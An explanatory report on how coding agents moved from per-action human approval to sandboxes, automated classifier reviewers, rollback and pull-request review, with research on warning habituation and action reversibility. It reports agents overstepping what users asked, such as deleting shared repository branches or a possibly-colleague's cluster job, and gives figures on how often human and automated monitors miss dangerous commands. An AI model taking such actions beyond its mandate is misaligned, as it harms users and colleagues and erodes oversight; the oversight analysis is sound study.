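# Sandboxes, rollback and pull-request review in place of approving each action of an AI agent

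## What is per-action approval, and what is replacing it?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Each tool call is one action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request to an online service. Per-action approval means that a person must accept each tool call before it runs. It was the default in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the program could read files freely but needed permission to change anything or to run most commands.

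During 2025 and 2026, the companies that sell coding agents moved away from per-action approval. Their agents now do much of their work inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. Software keeps logs and restore points, and a person reviews the finished work.

### One task, done two ways

Suppose an online shop still accepts expired discount codes, and a developer asks an agent to fix this. The model receives the request and a list of tools, and it produces a tool call, such as a search for "discount" in the shop's files. The program around the model runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes further calls to open the checkout file, edit a line so that the checkout compares the code's expiry date with today's, and run the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software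 still works as it should. A test fails because a software package is missing, so the agent downloads the package and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call.

Per-action approval puts a pause inside that loop. In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the example, the search runs without a prompt, and the developer then answers four prompts, for the edit, the first test run, the download and the second test run. Four are manageable, but a task of several hours may produce hundreds, and the developer has to stay at the screen because the agent does nothing while it waits for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as the drawback of the old default, because nobody could start a large task and walk away.

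The other way to do the task is as a background job, which takes a few terms to explain. A repository is the folder that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them; a team usually keeps a shared copy on a service such as GitHub. A branch is a parallel version of the project that someone can change without affecting the main version. A diff shows the lines of code that a change adds or removes. In the discount example, it might be three lines long. A pull request is a proposal to add a branch's changes to the main version. It displays the diff so that others can review it before the changes are added. To merge a pull request is to accept it, which makes the changes part of the shared main version. The changes reach customers at deployment, when the team, or an automatic process started by the merge, puts the new version on the machines that run the shop.

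Google's coding agent Jules worked this way from its launch in May 2025. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), Jules took a task, started a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre), installed the packages the project needed, wrote tests, made the changes, ran the tests and opened a pull request. The agent searches, edits and downloads in the same loop as before, but no prompt interrupts it. The developer comes back to a diff, test results and usually a run record, which is a log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

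### Where people can still correct a mistake

These two ways of working differ in when a person can step in. A person can do so at several points in the life of a change, and different points are suited to handling different mistakes.

The earliest check comes before the action runs, which is the only point at which per-action approval operates. For example, the agent's test command might point at the shop's real customer database, and the tests might begin by emptying whatever database they find. A developer who reads and understands the approval prompt can refuse the command, leaving nothing to repair. The direct substitute for the developer's approval is an automated reviewer, a second model that judges the proposed call.

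The next chance comes after the action but before its effects leave the agent's environment. If the machine holds only a copy of the code and has no password for the real database, the same command fails, or empties a practice database that disappears with the machine. A sandbox like this provides protection even if nobody notices the command. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of files, data or program state, also help at this stage. If an agent has damaged a project, the developer can return the files to their state of an hour ago, which is called rollback.

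A sandbox does not stop other mistakes, because they are ordinary edits that happen to be wrong. For example, the agent might compare dates in the wrong time zone, so that codes expire some hours early. A reviewer could catch this in the pull request, before the merge, by reading the three changed lines and perhaps asking about time zones. But the reviewer sees only the proposed change to the code, and would not learn from it that the agent had also sent the customer list to an outside service.

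If the reviewer misses the time-zone error, the team can still correct it after release, using methods that are older than AI agents. In a staged rollout, the team gives the new version to a small share of users and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the blast radius, which is how much damage a single faulty change can do. Once someone spots the fault, the team can put the previous version back.

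By then, however, some customers may have acted on what they saw, either paying full price on the last evening of a promotion or buying elsewhere. Restoring the old code helps only later customers. For the others, the remaining option is compensation, which is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. If neither restoration nor acceptable compensation is possible, the action was irreversible.

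The substitutes move most human correction from the first of these moments to the later ones. This seems better for the time-zone bug, because a reviewer with the whole diff and the test results is better placed to judge the change than someone answering a prompt about one edit in the middle of a run. But an e-mail to every customer leaves the environment as soon as the agent sends it, people read it within minutes, and it never appears in a pull request. The only options are to check it before it is sent or apologize afterward.

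### How the products changed

Anthropic began the shift in Claude Code in October 2025 with two features. One was a sandbox for commands on the user's own computer, which let the agent work within set limits with fewer approval prompts. The other was Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in an isolated cloud environment with a copy of the repository. Users can start several of these sessions at once and turn a completed session into a pull request.

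Auto mode followed as a preview in March 2026. It replaces the person approving each call with a classifier, a second model that allows calls it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. On 7 August Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October the company added that most of its Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week, extending the change beyond programming tools. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic keeps Manual mode as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Other users can switch back to Manual mode with a keystroke.

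OpenAI has changed the default less. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing*, every permission system determines what an agent can touch and when it must ask. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies mainly on limiting what the agent can touch. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default reads files, edits them and runs commands inside the current project folder without asking, with the network switched off, and asks for approval when it needs to go outside those limits. Codex also checks whether the folder is under version control, which records a repository's history and so makes mistakes easier to correct. If it is not, the recommended setting is read-only. The cloud version runs in an isolated container and is also offline by default while the agent works.

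In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers requests to cross the boundary. It remains optional. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users must enable the other modes in settings before they can pick them. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI turns Auto-review on and requires the sandbox.

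Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, once offered a mode called "Ask Every Time". It retired the mode on 22 May 2026, according to the change log in its *Run Modes*, and a week later made its own version of Auto-review the recommended default. Users can still get the old behaviour by choosing the mode that runs only pre-approved actions and leaving the list of those actions empty. Each of Cursor's cloud agents has its own machine and never asks for approval. These agents can still connect to databases and other companies' services, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*.

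GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly the Copilot coding agent, is the clearest example of review at the end. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment, one branch and at most one pull request per task, and a hard limit of 59 minutes per session. People approve the work after the agent has written the code. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can push code only to branches set aside for it, GitHub's automated workflows don't run until someone with write access starts them, and the person who requested the work cannot approve the pull request.

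Jules instead put its human check near the beginning, showing the user a plan before it wrote any code. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that a timer would eventually approve the plan if the user had gone elsewhere. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent, added to criticise and revise plans that no person approves, and reports 9.5% fewer failed tasks as a result. That figure measures task completion, so it doesn't show whether the critic catches the plans a person would have refused.

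Google is closing Jules, as Hale (2026) reported in early November in *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*, but it is not abandoning background work. In a statement carried by 凤凰网's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google said it was building what it had learned into Antigravity, its newer coding platform, which is to combine background tasks on remote machines with an environment for working alongside agents. Antigravity still has some approval prompts. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who wanted no prompts was advised to change settings in four places, because the sandboxed mode still requires review for anything outside trusted folders.

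### The commercial case for fewer interruptions

An agent that waits for a person can only work as fast as that person answers. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer in the article who works at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at ten in the evening, and it ran until five and produced three pull requests. He usually has three or four sessions open at once, which would be hard to manage if each stopped for approval at every command.

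In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), all OpenAI staff, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped for a human in the other three. This drop from 720 interruptions to three is the basis for the claim that Codex pauses for people roughly 200 times less often with auto-review.

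These are vendors' figures about their own products, and they measure activity. Anthropic does not report how many of the additional pull requests teams merged, or how many needed repair afterwards. It also does not explain how it made the comparison, and people who adopt auto mode may already have been heavier users. The drop in interruptions is easier to believe, since these features are designed to reduce them. Both companies also give a safety reason for reducing prompts, saying that people who face them constantly stop reading them or turn off the checks.

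The customers in Vorwerck's article still use approval for some work. Zhou goes back to an interactive mode when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, and reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or e-mails. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. In all these cases, the effects leave the agent's environment at once, so sandboxes, checkpoints and pull requests help least. For everything else, the new arrangement interrupts people less, but they keep the ability to correct what an agent has done only if they can still find and fix its mistakes when they eventually look.

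## Did approving each action ever catch the dangerous ones?

How much people lose by giving up per-action approval depends on how many dangerous actions it stopped. The direct evidence on coding agents dates from 2026, and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which sells a replacement. But researchers have studied security warnings for about twenty years, and permission prompts closely resemble them, since both interrupt a person in the middle of a task and require a decision about whether to continue.

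### Security warnings and habituation

By the early 2010s, many security experts believed that people click through warnings almost regardless of their content, and several laboratory studies seemed to support this. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied ordinary browsing instead. They recorded how Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data responded to about 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013.

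Browsers show malware warnings before sites that spread malicious software, phishing warnings before sites that trick people into handing over passwords, and SSL warnings when they cannot confirm a site's identity. The table gives the click-through rate (the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site) for each type.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
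| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, so the experts had been too pessimistic. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, because both browsers relied on a list with very few false entries. Harmless faults, such as a badly configured server, often triggered SSL warnings because the browser could not tell them apart from an attack. Chrome also repeated its SSL warning on every visit to a site, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted it.

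Akhawe and Felt could not say how much of the gap between 33% and 70% came from this repetition. Chrome blocked some sensitive sites with SSL errors, while Firefox let users decide, and they were probably more careful there. That difference alone might explain up to 15 points of the gap. But they found signs of fatigue within Chrome. The most common SSL error made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time, against 57% for expired certificates, which were rarer. They also clicked through it faster, with about half the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

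A coding agent's permission prompts are more like the SSL warnings than the malware warnings, because they appear often and mostly concern harmless commands. Technical skill may not help much either. Akhawe and Felt assumed that Linux users and people running pre-release browsers were more skilled than average, and found that these groups clicked through several of the warnings more often than other users.

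Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, begins almost at once with warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings and found a large drop in activity in the visual processing areas by the second exposure (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*). Attention to the warnings fell over the five days, although it partly recovered overnight.

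Brain activity doesn't show what people will do, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 102 students on their own Android phones. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. They had first passed a quiz on four permissions that should make them refuse an app, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and they knew they could lose course credit for recommending too many apps that asked for these. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, about a third of which listed a forbidden permission. Students whose warnings always looked the same still went from refusing 87% of the dangerous apps to refusing 55%.

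The students had an easier task than someone supervising a coding agent, because they knew exactly what to look for and encountered it almost every day. A supervisor may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon with nothing wrong in any of them.

Habituation can also carry over to a warning the person has never seen. In an experiment by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman on what they believed were outside websites. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, while others first dismissed 14 routine notices about their score. When the warning looked like those notices, the odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times higher in the second group, equivalent to roughly 46% of people instead of 25%. Two warnings that looked quite different showed no significant increase. To test whether people were simply tired, the researchers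 showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People reacted to the duck about as quickly after 14 notices as after none, so fatigue was an unlikely explanation.

This is a problem for per-action approval because its prompts all look alike. In the discount-code example, the prompts to run the tests and to empty a database might differ by only one line of text.

### Prompts that people do read

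Better design can recover much of the lost attention, though it usually takes people longer to respond. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) showed people a dialog asking them to install software before playing an online game. The dialog named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 61% installed the impostor's software and 63% installed the genuine product. When people had to retype the publisher's name first, the figures were 32% and 60%. Retyping therefore made people more selective, since mere annoyance would have reduced installations of both products equally.

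The same researchers then tested habituation directly by having participants dismiss as many copies of one dialog as they could. After two and a half minutes, a previously irrelevant line of text changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of those with the ordinary dialog pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did. Printing the line in yellow on black, following the usual advice for warning labels, raised the first figure to only 15%. Designs that delayed the click, or made people do something with the text before proceeding, raised it to between 43% and 73%, and retyping the text worked best.

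A year later, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues examined whether these gains survive more repetition. With the ordinary dialog, heavier exposure cut the share of people who noticed the change to a third. Some of the improved designs also became less effective. The two that stayed effective both forced people to interact with the changed text. Varying a warning's appearance also helps, but in the app-store experiment, students whose warnings kept changing still went from refusing 87% of dangerous apps to refusing 76%. Extra clicks alone seem to do little. Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of Firefox users who had taken the first two steps past an SSL warning also took the third.

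Google tried another method when it redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. It made the "Back to safety" button stand out and hid the link to proceed behind a button marked "Advanced". According to SecurityWeek, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in a controlled field experiment, and from 37% to 62% after release. People still understood the new warning hardly any better than the old one.

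That method works poorly for agents. A browser can push everyone to leave a suspicious website because leaving is nearly always safe and rarely causes much inconvenience. Someone who refuses most of a coding agent's requests gets no work done, so the prompt has to help them tell bad requests from good ones. Retyping part of a command might do this, but few developers would put up with it a hundred times a day. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, even a design that only required swiping the mouse across the text added three or four seconds once people had learned to use it. Such measures make sense only if there are few prompts.

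### How people answer an agent's prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that a reviewer misses dangerous actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refuses only those ten has an approval rate of 99%, and someone who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%. At 97%, the user refuses 30 requests, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none of them. OpenAI's Auto-review, an automated reviewer, approved 99% of the requests in the company's snapshot, and OpenAI presents this as the system working well. Judging any reviewer requires knowing how many of the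 dangerous requests it stopped.

Anthropic's figure for plans is better evidence about users' attention. Claude can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these. The same people evidently can push back when the question seems worth their time. A plan comes once, near the start, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do to a project the user knows. But users often reject a plan just because they want to improve it, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. A plan also might not reveal the problem in the discount-code example, where "run the tests" sounds harmless and the danger depends on which database the tests empty.

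Many users had also been reducing per-action approval themselves by writing allow-rules in Claude Code, which approve certain commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python or Node to run without a prompt, which is nearly as permissive, because an agent can write a Python script that deletes files or sends data elsewhere.

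A bypass mode also lets users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in it, and 62% of users had at some point either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For these people, the alternative to an automated reviewer was often no review. These figures also make the approval rate harder to interpret, because it counts only the prompts that people still saw. People who have exempted routine commands might be expected to refuse a larger share of the remaining prompts, yet the approval rate Anthropic reports went up.

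### A test with 1,053 people

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic ran a study through a research vendor. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

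The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows that a person would have added little as a second check. People caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. That is well below their overall rate of 13.6%, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also unusually hard for people.

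Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the timing was random. Habituation also cannot be the whole explanation, because about five out of six testers who saw the command early missed it.

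If an agent makes three dangerous requests over a long session and the person has a 5% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance of stopping at least one. At the early rate of 17%, that chance would be about 43%. The classifier, at 89%, would almost certainly stop at least one, but there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one got through. These calculations treat each decision as independent, which probably overstates the chance that either reviewer stops at least one. Someone who has stopped reading will probably miss all three, and a classifier that misjudges one command may also misjudge similar ones.

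Real developers probably do better than 13.6%. The testers lost nothing if a command wiped the project, and they may have assumed, correctly, that the vendor would not let them do any real damage. Older research repeatedly ran into this problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of SSL warnings in which more than 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task. Click-through rates for a similar warning were much lower in the field. The testers also lacked a developer's knowledge of the project, such as which database held real customers.

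The study's task was also easier than real life because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was watching. The incidents in Anthropic's internal log are subtler. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches from the shared copy of the repository. A tired reviewer could easily approve that, even though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

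Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the classifier that would replace the prompts. It has not published the commands, so outsiders cannot tell whether they suited its classifier. It also does not report how often the testers refused harmless requests, or how often the classifier blocked them in the same sessions. Those rates matter because a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands simply by refusing more. The study used the ordinary prompt, and one that made people retype the name of the database, or that made destructive commands look different, would have been harder for the classifier to beat. Even so, the gap is large. If real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. The result supports the claim that routine prompts are a poor safeguard, but it is weaker evidence of how a careful owner of a live system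 would perform.

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was about as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike testers, these users had something at stake, but they chose their own mode. People who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have brought riskier work to manual mode. Some manual sessions may also have had broad allow-rules, which could have let the harmful command run without a prompt.

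### When approval is worth keeping

Approval did sometimes catch real mistakes. To evaluate its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted, and it found some of them because an employee had refused the action at the prompt. These employees were working on their own tasks, so at least some people were reading the prompts during ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 cases it found this way, or how many similar actions employees approved.

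The person approving an action can also know things that an automated reviewer doesn't. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though that job might have belonged to a colleague. A user who read the approval prompt would know from the name whether the job was theirs, while an automated reviewer could only notice that the agent was guessing. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

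It is hard to keep people careful, and research on warnings suggests asking them less often. A sandbox can help. Anthropic reported that its sandbox cut prompts by 84% in internal use, which would reduce 50 prompts in a session to eight. Based on the results from the 1,053 testers, that might raise the catch rate from around 5% to around 17%, which is still low. Larger gains would probably need prompts that look different when the stakes are higher and that make the person engage with the important detail, such as the name of the database or the recipient of an e-mail. The experiments with retyping suggest that this can work, at least for dialogs in a browser.

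Approval also settles who is responsible. When a developer accepts a command that deletes customer records, the run record can show who allowed it, which is useful to an employer or customer who wants to know why it happened. But a developer who has accepted 60 prompts that afternoon probably did not read the command, so the record gives the company someone to blame without having given the customer much protection. A developer who approves one database deletion a week has time to check what it will delete.

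## Which actions can be undone at all?

Losing the chance to refuse an action matters less if somebody can undo it afterwards. But "undo" can mean either exact restoration, which puts the affected files, data or settings back as they were, or compensation, which makes up for the action but leaves a trace. If an agent at the online shop changes a price in an unpublished draft and then changes it back, that is restoration. Refunding the second payment after charging a customer twice is compensation, because the customer still has two extra lines on a bank statement and perhaps an overdraft fee.

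*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats two states as equivalent when no observer can tell them apart. By that definition, whether an undo is exact depends on who is looking and what they look at. For example, a restored database may store the same rows in a different place on the disk, a difference that would matter to hardly anyone.

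### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) splits an agent's state in two. The epistemic state, E, is what the model has in its context, such as its instructions, earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. The world state, W, is what the agent's actions have changed outside that context. Software can always roll back E by cutting off the conversation at an earlier point, and the model then continues as if the later steps had never happened. But this doesn't change W. If the agent sent an e-mail in a deleted step, the recipient still has it, and the agent's context no longer contains a record of sending it.

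Zhai and colleagues then sort actions by their effect on W. In the table, exec(a) is the change that action a makes, and id means no change. The symbol ∘ joins two changes, and the one on the right happens first.

| Class | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action does not modify W; exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a) | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible (R) | An inverse a⁻¹ exists such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
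| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse exists, but a further action comp(a) leaves W in an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

The formula for the idempotent class is looser than the description beside it, because it requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting the only copy of a customer list would therefore count as harmless, since deleting it again changes nothing further. The rest of the theory relies on the description, and the formula that matches it is exec(a) ≡ id, which means the action leaves the state unchanged.

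The line between compensable and irreversible actions is also less sharp than the notation suggests, because somebody has to decide what is acceptable. One customer can easily pay a cancellation fee that another cannot afford. An action's class can also change over time. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale but adds "bounded" reversibility, for actions whose inverse works only while some condition holds. A flight booking with free cancellation for 24 hours would be an example. *POLAR* scores a series of actions by its least reversible step, so forty easily reversed edits followed by one message to an outsider score zero.

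### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues also give each task T a reversibility ratio, which is the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ(T) = (number of I and R tools) ÷ (number of all tools available for T)

If an agent has 16 tools for reading and editing files and four for sending messages and making payments, its ratio of reversible tools to all tools is 16/20, or 0.8. A team can calculate this before the task starts, which makes it convenient for deciding what to let an agent do alone.

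But the ratio counts each tool once, however often the agent uses it. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions should contain at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that would cause unavoidable loss if they later proved wrong, or at least ten in a run of 50 for the agent above. This follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, and a coding agent may read and edit hundreds of files for every message it sends.

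In actual use, by contrast, irreversible actions appear to be rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. At that rate, a run of 50 actions would contain 0.4 irreversible ones on average. The 0.8% figure is rough, because Claude classified the calls, some of the actions may have been simulated, and the sample over-represents long coding tasks with repeated edits. It also excludes compensable actions.

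### Why better planning does not help afterwards

The main result in *Revisable by Design* concerns a user who changes the instructions while the agent is working. It applies equally to a user who discovers a mistake, because in both cases the agent has done something that conflicts with what the user now wants. If the conflicting action was idempotent, there is nothing to undo. If it was reversible, the agent has to run the inverse, which usually takes little work. If it was compensable, the agent has to carry out the compensation, and no algorithm can avoid that work once the action has happened. If it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request.

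The proof takes one line per class because the result follows directly from the definitions. A compensable action has no exact inverse, so the agent needs a compensating action, which Zhai and colleagues define as having a cost above zero. An irreversible action has no compensation, so its effect remains even though the new request rules it out. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, so a better model cannot change the conclusion.

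The proposition is slightly too strong, because the irreversible class includes actions that the agent could compensate for, but only at an absurdly high cost. It also applies only once the action has happened, when the available tools limit what the agent can do. Before then, a good planner can avoid the conflict by leaving the payment until the end of the task or asking a question first. Zhai and colleagues recommend deferring irreversible steps and giving tools a built-in way to cancel.

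An experiment can show how much work an agent saves by undoing only what it must, though it cannot confirm the proposition, which is true by definition. The researchers built StreamBench, a set of three simulated office tasks (planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report) with 12 to 15 steps each. Just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user changed the instructions to contradict that action. A judging model scored the final result from 1 to 5. The table shows averages for the model DeepSeek-V3 over 144 runs per method.

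| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Earlier steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to just before the first conflicting action | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Compensate for everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carry on under the new instruction, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |
| Know the new instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict produced about the same quality as starting again and threw away far less work. The case for undoing anything at all is weaker. When half of the tools were compensable or irreversible, going back scored 2.84 and carrying on scored 2.96. When three quarters were, both scored 2.92. These scores probably come from a different set of runs than the overall averages, because the overall average for carrying on, 2.78, is also its lowest score at any ratio. With the smaller model Claude Haiku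 4.5, going back did no better than ignoring the new instruction (2.07 against 2.08).

The breakdown supports the broader idea that an agent can correct less when fewer of its actions are reversible. With only idempotent and reversible tools, an agent that started again scored 3.93, about the same as one that had known the instruction from the start (3.89). With a ratio of 0.25, the agent that started again scored 2.67 and the other scored 3.36. But the tools were all simulated and the researchers had labelled them in advance, so no real recipient had to decide whether a correction was good enough.

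### Three conditions for exact restoration

An action may have an inverse that the agent cannot use, or that does not put everything right. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the person or agent responsible must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent changes a price on the live shop, for example, a log may contain the old price, but the agent may lack permission to restore it, and customers may already have ordered.

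These conditions define the second of five levels, R0 to R4. Waghmare and Sufi applied the levels to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

| Level | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | 333 |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | 31 |
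| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are rated R4 and only 31 (15%) R1. The 57% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.8%, because the registry counts each tool once, even if agents hardly ever call it. The registry also rates a tool by the most serious thing it can do, unless a rule identifies a safer use. A tool that accepts any database command may therefore be rated R4 even though most of its calls are harmless.

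The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and a review cast doubt on many of them. Sufi examined 150 of the tools, including every tool at R1 and R2, and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Agreement was lowest for the 31 tools labeled R1. Sufi rated only one of them at R1, 15 at R2, ten at R3 and five at R4. Sufi agreed with the R4 label for 30 of the 34 tools sampled from that level.

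Much of the disagreement was about what to count. For example, an agent might edit an entry in a company's issue tracker, which then automatically e-mails everyone who follows it. The registry treats the e-mails as incidental and rates only the edit, which the agent can reverse. A reviewer who counts the e-mails as disclosure will choose R4. The ratings also rested on different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether to allow for things that might go wrong. But the review is poor evidence about which side was right. Sufi is one of the two authors, and an AI system proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, which he approved in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because the system rated a browser search tool R0 and overlooked the tool's option to write results to a file.

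Waghmare and Sufi also ran some of the tools, and the results suggest why it is hard for a tool to qualify as R1. The registry gives that label to the tool that commits changes in the version-control program Git, on the grounds that a standard command reverses a commit. The command restored the files and the branch, but if the commit completed a merge, it did not restore Git's record that a merge had been in progress. Closing a browser tab had no single level, because the result depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

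### Messages that leave the system

The condition about outsiders has a long history in fault-tolerant computing, where programs save checkpoints so that they can restart from the latest one after a crash. If a program crashes after sending a message and restarts from a checkpoint saved before it sent the message, the receiver has a message that the sender has no record of sending. If the receiver belongs to the same system, the system can roll it back too. But rollback cannot undo effects outside the system, such as a page that a printer has printed or banknotes that a cash machine has paid out.

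Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), represent everything outside the system that receives its output as an "outside world process", which can never roll back or take part in the recovery. Before the system sends this process a message, it must make sure that it can recover the state it sent the message from, despite any later failure. Engineers call this the output commit problem. The message is usually delayed while the system saves what it needs for recovery.

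This rule prevents an agent from repeating an action because it restarted and forgot the first one, such as sending a second copy of an invoice. But the rule only makes the system recoverable, and a perfectly recoverable system can still send every customer the wrong price. To catch that error, the system has to hold the message until a person or an automated check has reviewed its contents.

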